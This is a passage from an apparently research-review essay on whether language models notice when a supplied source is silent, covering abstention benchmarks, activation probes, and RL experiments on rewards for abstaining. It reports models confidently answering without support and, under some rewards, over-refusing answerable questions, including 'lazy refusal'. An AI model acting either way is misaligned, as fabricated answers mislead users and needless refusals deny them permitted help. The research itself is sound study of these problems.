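If the third step is right, whether a model abstains should depend more on the prompt's wording than on the source's content. Moon's closed-book results fit this, since asking for either an answer or "I abstain" changed behavior far more than changing the required confidence did. A stricter test uses two nearly identical texts, only one of which contains the answer. A model that reacts only to familiar wording should respond the same way to both.

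For the fourth step, Ackermann and Emanuilov point to their Licensing Oracle, a program that checks a model's proposed answer against a database and blocks it if the database doesn't support it. In tests on U.S. rivers and on philosophers, every answer the program let through was correct. This shows that the checker works, but not that the model lacked a signal of its own, because a checker with the facts on file would catch any model's errors. Checking answers against a database is also a different task from noticing what a passage leaves out.

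### Six ways to spoil a question

The most detailed evidence that models are bad at this comes from Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*. They took 100 questions with a single passage and 100 with several documents, all of which leading models could answer. They then had language models alter the question or the text in one of six ways:

| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean the animal or the sports equipment |
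| Contradiction | The text gives revenue as both $10 million and $12 million |
| Missing information | The text doesn't name the chief executive |
| False premise | The question is about a "Mars division" that the company doesn't have |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, but the text gives two people's salaries |
| Request for an opinion | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the text gives only their sizes |

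Each alteration came in three strengths. At low strength the flaw is slight, and a competent model should still answer. At medium strength the model should decline, and at high strength the flaw is severe, often a logical paradox. The researchers kept an altered version only if every model that checked it approved it, which left 1,600 single-passage items and 1,506 with several documents. A human expert accepted 93.1% of the single-passage samples they reviewed and 88.3% of the multi-document samples.

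More than 30 models then had to answer each item or give a code naming the flaw. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy on single passages, at 73.0%. With several documents, its accuracy fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%.

These figures combine noticing a problem with naming it, because a refusal counted as correct only if the model gave the right code. A model that noticed a problem but called a contradiction "missing information" got no credit. Performance on the two skills can differ widely. On single passages, GPT-4o failed to decline only 4.3% of the items it should have declined, but its accuracy at naming the flaw was 54.1%.

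GPT-4o also declined more than 60% of the items it should have answered, so its low rate of missed refusals partly reflects a general tendency to decline. Those answerable items all contained a deliberate minor flaw, so its rate of needless refusals may be lower on ordinary questions.

Models did best on missing information, the alteration closest to a silent source. They did worst on the wrong level of detail, which they often labeled as missing information. Their success on missing information may come partly from overusing that label, which made up 25% of all predictions on single passages but was the correct label for only about 11% of the items. The confusion may not matter much to a user, since someone who asks for a city's average income and is told that the text doesn't give it has still been told the truth.

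Muhamed and colleagues call selective refusal trainable, because later training changed it. They compared versions of OLMo 2, an open model, that had learned by imitating sample replies with versions that had also learned from pairs of better and worse replies. Refusal accuracy was higher in the second group at every size, and 3.4 times as high at 7 billion parameters. But even the best OLMo 2 model in the size comparison reached only 19.3%, and the results don't establish how much training can improve the skill.

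Letting Claude 4 Sonnet think for up to 4,096 more tokens improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### What newer models do

The *RefusalBench* models date from 2025 or earlier. In October 2026, Thakur and colleagues reported on 27 models, some much newer, and found no significant link between a model's release date and how often it correctly abstained. They found no significant link with size either, although larger models answered more accurately. This supports the view that noticing when a source is silent is a separate skill that general progress doesn't automatically bring.

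Letting models judge their passages insufficient and request up to two more searches significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 of the 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Correct abstention averaged 46.4% with this option, while answer accuracy barely changed, rising from 68.5% to 69.3%. Without any retrieved text, turning on step-by-step reasoning significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of 13 models. In most of the cases where a model stopped abstaining, it denied the question's premise instead.

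Some premise denials may come from models that notice a source is silent but report it incorrectly. A model that reads the pages and replies that copper horse armor isn't a recognized item could have detected that the pages don't mention it, then drawn the wrong conclusion. Thakur and colleagues found that counting premise denials as abstentions changes their results on reasoning and release date, so part of the apparent lack of progress depends on how the grader treats these replies.

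A November 2026 pilot gives the clearest sign that models can detect gaps they don't report. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked models three-part questions about topics such as university admissions and supplied short reference material that covered some or all of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. When Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from the material and to say so when it didn't cover a part, the rates fell to 0% and 6%.

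Haiku withheld none of the covered parts and Llama only 7%. A model that couldn't tell covered parts from uncovered ones and simply became more cautious would have withheld covered parts too. Mohammadi concludes that the high rates without the instruction don't reflect "an inability to hold back."

The pilot has only 30 cases, all written by one person, and Haiku was also the judge. With a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rates with the instruction were 2% and 9%. That judge also flagged unsupported additions to 17% of the covered parts in Haiku's replies and 19% in Llama's. Many of the remaining additions were small extrapolations, such as turning "most programmes require 6.5" into "the score needed is 6.5". Models may therefore be good at noticing that a topic is absent but worse at noticing that a text stops slightly short of the answer.

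### When a passage gives the wrong answer

Setiawan's August 2026 study shows where this kind of instruction stops working. It required three small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, to mark each reply "answer" or "abstain". When told to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information, the models answered no more than 1% of questions whose passages lacked the answer.

Setiawan then replaced one of the five passages with an edited version that supported a wrong answer. For a question about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", for example, the edit changed Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. The models answered 41.6% of questions on average, ranging from 13.6% to 74.3% depending on the model and dataset. They repeated the planted error in 63% of those answers and gave the original answer in only 3%.

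Asking the models to reason about whether the passages were sufficient lowered the rate only to 37.8%. Comparing each answer with one the model gave from memory lowered it to 13.3%, but the share of questions the models answered when given good passages also fell, from 79.3% to 33.4%.

This is a serious problem for RAG systems, but it isn't evidence that models can't tell when a source is silent. The edited passage gives an answer, although a wrong one, and a model that answers "Anne Archer" has read it accurately. Setiawan similarly explains that an instruction to abstain prompts a model to check whether the text contains enough information, not whether that information is correct.

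The study also shows how much the setup matters. Without any instruction about abstaining, Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer than 4% of Setiawan's questions whose evidence was missing, but it filled 90% of the gaps in Mohammadi's pilot. Setiawan's prompt did tell it to use only the passages, and the reply form offered "abstain" as an option. The tasks differ in other ways, but a fixed inability can't easily explain such different results from one model.

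### Signals inside the model

To look directly for signs that a model detects a missing answer, researchers can examine its activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes a prompt. If these numbers differ systematically when the answer is missing, the model carries a signal that Ackermann and Emanuilov's second step rules out.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for such a signal in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They gave the models passages with and without the answer, averaged the activations for each group just before the reply began, and subtracted one average from the other:

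v = average activations (answer missing) − average activations (answer present)

They repeated this at different layers and positions. To choose among the resulting directions, they added each one to the model's activations and kept the one that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable". A new question then gets a score for how far its activations point along that direction:

score = (activations · v) ÷ length of v

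A score above a chosen threshold counts as a detection. On four datasets with supplied passages, this method caught an average of 83.6% of the unanswerable questions for Llama and 81.9% for Gemma. One dataset used documents that don't appear on the web, so memory probably doesn't explain the result there. Adding enough of the direction made the models abstain in 96% of cases, and removing it pushed them to answer even when the passage was insufficient.

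Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, looked for the same kind of signal in six newer open models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, on SQuAD 2.0 and tested it on MuSiQue. Every MuSiQue question appeared twice, once with the paragraphs needed to answer it and once with a key paragraph swapped for a similar one that lacked the fact. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random unanswerable item gets a higher score than a random answerable one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probe scored between 0.84 and 0.90, while a classifier trained on MuSiQue with only the words as input scored 0.48.

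These paired texts are close to the strict test the third step of the argument calls for, and the models' activations distinguish them. However, Kamiński and colleagues didn't alter the activations, so the result is a correlation and doesn't show whether these models use the signal when they reply.

Using the signal to control replies proved harder than finding it. In a test that mixed SQuAD passages with math problems and closed-book questions, four models behaved correctly 32–43% of the time by default. Making them abstain whenever a probe detected a gap raised this to 52–61%, but a one-line instruction to abstain did better, at 58–66%. The probe's threshold didn't work across different types of question. For the two models that Kamiński and colleagues examined more closely, the probe flagged nearly every math problem and no SQuAD questions.

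Models also carry signals about whether their own answers are correct, which is separate from whether a text contains the answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that activations early in a model's reasoning help separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Across different questions, they add little to what the question's difficulty already predicts. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) describes a RAG system that uses one probe for the model's memory and another for the retrieved text, and abstains when both scores are low. Such a system could give Ruth Calloway's name from memory while detecting that the record doesn't contain it.

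### Where the signal gets lost

If the signal is there, something must prevent it from reaching the reply. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. The researchers identified 17 words that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unclear" and "Insufficient", and computed a margin:

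margin = highest score for any other word − highest score for an abstention word

If the margin is zero or more, the model leans toward answering. This rule matched what the models then wrote 97.6% of the time. The table averages the ten models' results on each dataset.

| Dataset | Source supplied | AUROC of margin | Leaned toward answering when unanswerable | Leaned toward abstaining when answerable |
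|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Yes | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | Yes | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |
| KUQ | No | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |

The margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, but the models still lean toward answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. On MuSiQue, however, the models abstain needlessly far more often than they give unsupported answers.

To find the parts of the network responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each candidate component. They first trained the gates to widen the margin on answerable questions and narrow it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to close every gate, and the gates that stayed open marked components that promote answering. Separately, they applied pressure to open every gate, and the gates that stayed closed marked components that promote abstaining. Together, the two groups made up a median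 of 5.2% of the network's components.

The components that promote answering tend to come earlier in the network than those that promote abstention. By the time the later ones act, the lean toward answering is often too strong to reverse. Amplifying the answer-promoting components tenfold almost eliminated needless abstentions, but amplifying the abstention-promoting ones even a thousandfold left many unsupported answers.

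The answer-promoting components also help distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so removing them made the models answer more often rather than less.

The researchers then trained a small separate network to decide whether to answer, using only the activity of these components. Its decisions were correct 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points more than decisions based on the models' own margins. Needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar network trained on randomly chosen components did no better than the margins. On two datasets the first network was not trained on, accuracy rose by only 6.9 points, so some of the improvement probably came from learning the style of particular datasets.

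These results count against the claim that models have no signal that a source is silent. Models may still often lack the ability to turn that signal into the right reply. The results also don't explain why models lean so strongly toward answering. Rewards for answering could have caused this, or pretraining on text in which an answer usually follows a question could have. The study didn't compare models trained with different rewards.

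### How ability and incentive interact

A model's ability determines how well its internal signal separates silent sources from those that contain the answer, while its incentives affect how strong that signal must be before it declines. *RefusalBench* gives some evidence that models differ in this threshold. On single passages, models that answered fewer questions they should have declined tended to decline more questions they should have answered (a correlation of −0.78 between the two kinds of error).

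The invented test of 100 questions shows why both matter. Suppose the grader gives a point for each correct answer and each accurate statement that the source is silent, and 90% of the model's answers to answerable questions are correct.

| Model | Accurate reports (of 20) | Needless refusals (of 80) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 0 | 0 | 72.0 |
| Weak signal, declines readily | 16 | 24 | 66.4 |
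| Strong signal, declines readily | 19 | 2 | 89.2 |

The model with the weak signal scores lower than one that always answers, even though the grader credits accurate reports of silence, so it would do better to decline less often. With a strong signal, reporting silence raises the score by 17 points. But under a grader that credits only answers, even a strong signal doesn't raise the score. Training that credits accurate reports might also strengthen the signal.

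An experiment could test whether models cannot tell when a source is silent or have learned not to say so, by changing only the reward. Researchers would train several copies of one model on the same questions and documents for the same number of steps. One group of copies would earn credit only for matching a key that has an answer to every question. Another would also earn credit for correctly reporting that a document doesn't contain the answer. The documents would need to be unpublished, and each question would appear both with and without the passage that answers it.

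Before and after training, the researchers would measure how often each copy reports that the source is silent, how often it declines needlessly, and how well a probe distinguishes the two versions of each question. If incentives are the main cause, the copies should end up with equally clear internal signals but very different replies. If ability is the main cause, the signal should be weak in every copy, and rewarding reports of silence should mostly produce needless refusals. If the signal becomes clearer only in the copies rewarded for these reports, the reward has improved the ability to tell when a source is silent.

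A probe might find information that the model never uses, so the researchers should also add and remove the signal, as Lavi and colleagues did, and check whether the replies change. They should test every copy on new kinds of documents and differently worded prompts as well. A copy that had learned only a verbal habit, as Ackermann and Emanuilov predict, would report silence accurately on familiar documents and prompts but not on new ones.

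## What training experiments show about answer-only rewards

Some researchers have trained copies of a model identically except for the reward for abstaining, and others have compared models before and after training that rewarded only correct answers. In these studies, answer-only rewards nearly eliminate abstention. Whether wrong answers become more common depends on how much the training also improves the model's ability to answer. Most of the studies count all wrong answers together, so their figures mix confabulations with misreadings and ordinary mistakes.

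### From answer key to training signal

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the form of reinforcement learning described earlier, in which training favors replies that score above the average for their group. How strongly it favors or discourages a reply depends on the reply's advantage, which also takes into account the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the group's rewards are:

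advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose a model again writes eight replies about who designed the bridge. An answer-only reward gives 1 to the right name and 0 to everything else. A three-level reward gives 1 to the right name, 0 to a report of silence and −1 to a wrong name. The advantages would be:

| Eight replies | Reward | Right name | Wrong name | Report of silence |
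|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 5 wrong, 2 reports | Answer-only | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 1 right, 5 wrong, 2 reports | Three-level | +2.12 | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| 0 right, 6 wrong, 2 reports | Answer-only | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0 right, 6 wrong, 2 reports | Three-level | – | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 5 right, 1 wrong, 2 reports | Answer-only | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 5 right, 1 wrong, 2 reports | Three-level | +0.71 | −2.12 | −0.71 |

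Under the answer-only reward, a response saying that the record doesn't name the designer always ties for the lowest reward in its group, so its advantage can never be positive. The three-level reward makes such responses more likely when wrong names outnumber right ones, and less likely when the reverse is true. It can therefore teach a model to say that one record doesn't name the designer and to give the name from another record that does.

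The answer-only reward makes both abstentions and wrong names less likely, yet abstentions disappear while wrong answers survive. One likely reason is that wrong answers have the same form as right ones. Rewarding "Ruth Calloway designed it" on one question makes a sentence of that form more likely on the next, but "The record doesn't say" is never rewarded. Ravikumar explains the effects of training on math problems in a similar way, arguing that the model learns to always produce a number.

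### Whether wrong answers become more common

The clearest comparison comes from Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of questions with accompanying web pages. One copy of each model got a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, which produces the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Another copy got the three-level reward. They tested the models on CRAG and three other datasets, with and without retrieved documents, and always allowed "I don't know" as a reply.

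Each cell below gives the average percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order. The abstention figures are calculated from the other two.

| Model | Before training | Answer-only reward | Three-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
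| Qwen, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |

The answer-only reward gave the highest accuracy in every row and cut abstention to 2% or less. Wrong answers rose by 4 to 10 points in three rows but fell by 6 points for Llama with documents. In that row, right answers rose by 14.5 points, more than the 8.2 points of abstentions the model could lose. Answer-only rewards therefore don't always increase false answers, because training can also make a model a better reader, and that improvement can outweigh the lost abstentions when documents contain the answers.

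When a document doesn't contain the answer, better reading can't produce it. *TruthRL* comes closest to testing this with a group of CRAG questions that almost no version of the model got right, even with documents. The answer-only copy got nearly all of them wrong, but this is largely a result of how the researchers chose the questions, since a model that never abstains must be wrong when it can't answer. The three-level copy's 84.5% abstention rate on these questions is more informative. Some of the questions may have had documents that lacked the answer, and others may just have been hard.

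Training a model to imitate the answer key can have a similar effect without reinforcement learning. When Wei and colleagues did this with Llama, it stopped abstaining. When it answered without documents, its wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2% and its accuracy fell from 32.1% to 24.8%.

### Math problems with a missing fact

A math problem with a key fact removed is a simple example of a silent source, because the text no longer contains enough to work out the answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used such problems to measure how ordinary training affects abstention. They started with 40,307 competition problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of them unanswerable, for instance by deleting a fact or making it vague. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and judged 87% of the changes successful.

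In one example, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive numbers, and the model must use the average of the remaining numbers to find the erased one. The altered problem no longer gives the first number in the list. After ordinary training, a model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

Shi and colleagues trained four models and told each one to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Training only on answerable problems cut Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's abstention rate on a separate set of unanswerable problems from 30% to 8%. The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with altered ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The table compares the two kinds of training. MATH-500 and AMC23 are tests of answerable problems.

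| Model | Unanswerable problems declined: ordinary → mixed | MATH-500 accuracy | AMC23 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

The smallest model began to abstain reliably only when altered problems made up 30% of its training. At a 50% share, Qwen2.5 7B's average accuracy on answerable problems had fallen from about 55% to 45%.

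These rewards were still only ones and zeros, and abstaining on an answerable problem still earned nothing. The result supports the idea that an answer key that lists "I don't know" as the correct answer for unanswerable problems can restore abstention without a penalty for wrong answers. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the second group of models also practiced on a new kind of problem. A cleaner comparison would give every model the same altered problems and change only whether abstaining on them earned credit.

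The mixed training also affected responses to questions outside math. Qwen2.5 7B declined 94% of questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens are located, up from 1% before the training. But the study's answerable test questions were all about math, so the 94% could partly reflect a habit of declining factual questions in general.

### How much credit abstaining needs

In *TruthRL*, the answer-only reward treats abstaining as badly as answering wrongly. Wei and colleagues also tried rewards between and above the two main settings. These are Llama's results on CRAG with documents:

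| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, same as a wrong answer | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Penalizing abstention slightly less than an error had the largest effect. Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to −0.5 reduced wrong answers by 12.6 points and right answers by only 2.6 points. Raising it from 0 to +0.5 reduced right answers more (6.1 points) than wrong ones (3.6 points).

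In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a similar tradeoff in a search agent, a model that can run several searches before it answers. They first taught Qwen2.5 7B to search by having it imitate a larger model, then trained it with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. When abstaining also earned 0, the agent got 55.2% of questions right and 43.6% wrong, and abstained on 1.2%. When abstaining earned 0.2, it got 48.8% right and 27.3% wrong, and abstained on 23.9%.

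Without the initial training in searching, even a reward of 0.05 for abstaining led the agent to abstain on 99.9% of questions. The researchers attribute this to "lazy refusal", since declining takes far less work than searching. The advantage formula may also contribute. If none of the replies in a group is right, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward, so 0.05 encourages abstention as strongly as 1 would. An agent that at first often fails to find the answer can therefore learn to decline before it learns to search.

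Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by giving more credit for abstaining on questions that an earlier version of the agent usually got wrong, and by lowering the credit when the agent abstained too often overall. At their best setting, the agent got 52.9% of questions right and 27.9% wrong. The fixed reward of 0.2 had produced about the same number of wrong answers but 4 fewer right ones per 100 questions.

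A model's ability also affects how it responds to the reward. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions without a source. Each question had four possible answers plus "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 and a wrong answer −1, while the reward for abstaining, r, varied. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. Answering therefore earns more than abstaining only when p is above (1 + r) ÷ 2. The last two columns of the table give right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

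| Reward for abstaining | Chance of being right needed to answer | Granite 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, a blind guess among four options was worth as much as abstaining, so it makes sense that neither model abstained. When the reward was +0.3, Granite abstained on every question. It had answered only 46.8% correctly before training, so unless it could pick out the questions it knew, its best policy was to abstain every time. Qwen started at 67.5% and kept answering most questions. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

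A reward can't reinforce a reply that the model never gives. On open-ended math problems, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training, and not at all after reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining. Jha and colleagues then trained it to imitate answers, a random 30% of which they had replaced with "I don't know", before applying reinforcement learning. It then abstained on 39% of problems. Compared with before any training, its wrong answers fell by about half, to 26%, but its right answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.

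Researchers can also keep the score for abstaining at zero and vary the penalty for errors. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, did this after finding that stating a penalty in the prompt barely changed how often leading models abstained. They trained Qwen3 1.7B on logic puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1, errors fell below 2%, and it abstained on about 10% of easy puzzles and 60% of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

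Around step 80 of training, the model trained with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300, it declined only 10% of them while still declining more than 95% of the hard ones. Over-refusal can therefore be temporary, and researchers who stop training early could mistake it for the final result.

The pattern was milder when Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 4B on competition math. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, with 87.6% of answers still right. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model declined 34% of the problems.

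A poor grader can also cause over-refusal. When Wei and colleagues replaced their judge model with a simple rule-based check, Llama got almost nothing right on CRAG and abstained on about 96% of questions. Such checks often reject correct answers worded differently from the key, so answering tends to bring less reward than abstaining. Replacing exact match with a better judge may therefore matter as much as choosing the right reward for abstaining.

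### Giving abstention the same reward as a right answer

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave full credit for abstaining. In their method, binary retrieval-augmented reward, the model answers from memory, and a second model compares the reply with web pages. The reply earns 0 if anything in it contradicts the pages and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it always earns 1.

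A model could get the maximum reward by abstaining on every question. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's behavior. They also stopped training if the model's score on any of ten tests of other abilities fell by more than 10%.

On PopQA, a closed-book test of factual questions, Qwen3 8B abstained on 55.2% of questions after training. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, and accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18% of all questions, so most of the new abstentions replaced errors. When told to guess, the model was 20.6% accurate, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had kept its knowledge and become more selective about using it.

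Chen and colleagues found that crediting abstention reduces errors, but they didn't train a copy on an answer key alone, so their results don't show whether answer-only rewards cause errors. One copy, trained with a judge's 0-to-10 rating of overall quality, made more false claims in long answers (65.4%, up from 61.9%) but gave slightly fewer wrong short answers (58.4%, down from 60.6%).

### What the model knows and what the text contains

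A model with a silent source may still know the answer. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, designed their training around this possibility. They sampled several answers from the model without a text to check whether it usually knew the answer, and had GPT-4o judge whether the retrieved passages contained it. They then trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies:

| Model knows the answer | Text contains the answer | Preferred reply | Rejected replies |
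|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The right answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | The right answer | "I don't know"; errors drawn from the text |
| No | Yes | The right answer | Wrong answers; "I don't know" |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Any answer, even the right one |

For the bridge question, a model that remembers Ruth Calloway's name learns to give it even though the record doesn't include it. If the model doesn't know the name, training rejects even the correct answer, "Ruth Calloway", as a lucky guess. The method therefore credits answers from memory only when the model can produce them reliably. It doesn't include a reply that says the record doesn't give the name and then supplies it from memory.

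After this training, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 75.9% of the questions that neither its memory nor the text could answer. But only 50.6% of its abstentions were on such questions, and the rest were needless. Qwen3 8B abstained on only 40.8% of those questions, but 71.5% of its abstentions were justified. Shin and colleagues also added components that estimate how strongly memory and text each support an answer, and they didn't train a copy with an answer-only reward for comparison, so their results can't isolate the effect of the reward.

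Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, are stricter about answers from memory. They treat a correct answer without evidence from the text as a flaw, and reward a model for judging whether the text is sufficient, finding the key evidence and then answering or abstaining. The two methods would train a model to respond differently when the text doesn't contain the answer, so developers have to decide whether they want answers from memory before they choose a reward.

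### Reasoning models and the versions they came from

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared finished models instead of training new ones. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, some of which come with a text. It tested two reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, against the ordinary models they were built from. On average, the reasoning models abstained correctly 24% less often, and they sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt while reasoning.

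This comparison is weaker evidence than a controlled change of reward. It rests on two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, each compared with the model it was trained from. The extra training changed what the models practiced on and how long their replies were, as well as any incentive to answer. Both reasoning models also learned by imitating worked solutions, not directly from rewards. They might have learned from those solutions to always give an answer, but the comparison can't show where that habit began.

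The same study includes a closer comparison using Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for replies that a program could verify, reduced correct abstention. Together, the stages improved abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question, but not on questions about a text that leaves out necessary details, which are the closest to questions about a silent source.

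The effect may also spread to tasks that the training didn't include. Ravikumar describes a 2026 study by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on math problems that involved no tools made models more likely to call software tools that weren't available.

### What the experiments leave open

The table sorts the studies by how directly they bear on silent sources.

| Study | Source supplied | Only the reward differed | Over-refusal |
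|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | With and without | Yes | Not measured directly; 6 to 10 points fewer right answers than with the answer-only reward |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, through search | Yes, in the runs with a fixed reward | Almost total without initial lessons in searching |
| Shi and colleagues | Only the problem text | No, the training problems changed too | Accuracy on answerable problems fell by up to 10 points |
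| Chen and colleagues | No | No answer-only copy | Right answers fell slightly |
| Jha and colleagues | No | Yes, in the runs with reinforcement learning alone | Up to 100% abstention |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | No | Almost; a few settings differed at zero penalty | Total at the highest penalty |
| Shin and colleagues | Yes | No | 28% to 49% of abstentions were needless |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | In some datasets | No | Rare overall |

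Only two of the studies, one by Wei and colleagues and one by Zhang and colleagues, supplied a source and changed nothing but the reward. Neither reports separate results for questions whose retrieved text lacked the answer. Wei and colleagues also let their models answer from memory, so the models' extra wrong answers could have come from documents that lacked the answer, misread documents or faulty memory. The published averages don't show how many came from each.

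None of these rewards involves checking a claim about the source, either. The model earns credit for a general phrase such as "I don't know" rather than for saying that the source is silent.

There is even less evidence about the largest models. Every comparison that changed only the reward used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B with the three-level reward, which cut its wrong answers from 28.6% to 21.0% on average when it was given documents. But they didn't report results for a 70B model trained with the answer-only reward, so this result doesn't show whether that training would have made the model worse. Larger models start with fewer errors and may gain less from credit for abstaining, but developers may also train them for much longer on rewards that favor answering.

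The experiment proposed in the previous section could show whether the reward causes false answers about silent documents if it varied the reward for reporting that a document is silent. One set of model copies would get the same reward for this report as for a wrong answer, a second would get a reward halfway between those for a wrong and a right answer, and a third would get full credit, but only when the document really was silent. If false answers about silent documents rose only in the first set, while all three sets did equally well on documents that contain the answer, the reward would be the cause.

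A developer could test whether this holds for the largest models by saving a copy of a leading model just before reinforcement learning and running that stage twice, once with an answer-only reward and once with credit for accurately reporting that a source is silent. A full second run would be expensive, but abstention rates settled within 20 to 30 training steps in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, so a short run might reveal a large difference.

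## Scores that subtract points for wrong answers

In the training experiments, models abstained more when the reward penalized wrong answers more than abstentions. Test designers can do the same in a benchmark with a *wrong-answer penalty*, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention, and a negative score for a wrong answer. A developer who picks models by this score has less reason to prefer one that guesses.

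### When an answer is worth the risk

Call the penalty k, so that a wrong answer scores −k. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is:

expected score = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−k) = p(1 + k) − k

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only when p(1 + k) is greater than k, which means:

p > k ÷ (k + 1)

The model whose town record doesn't name the designer gives Ruth Calloway a 2% chance of being the one. If k is 1, naming her scores 0.02 − 0.98, or −0.96, on average. Even a penalty of 0.03 would make abstaining the better choice.

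The table rescores the invented test of 100 questions. The Guesser got 75 right and 25 wrong. The Reporter got 72 right and 8 wrong, and abstained on 20. The Picker answered only the 10 easiest questions and got them all right.

| Penalty k | Chance of being right needed to answer | Guesser | Reporter | Picker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 75 | 72 | 10 |
| 0.5 | Above 33% | 62.5 | 68 | 10 |
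| 1 | Above 50% | 50 | 64 | 10 |
| 3 | Above 75% | 0 | 48 | 10 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −150 | 0 | 10 |

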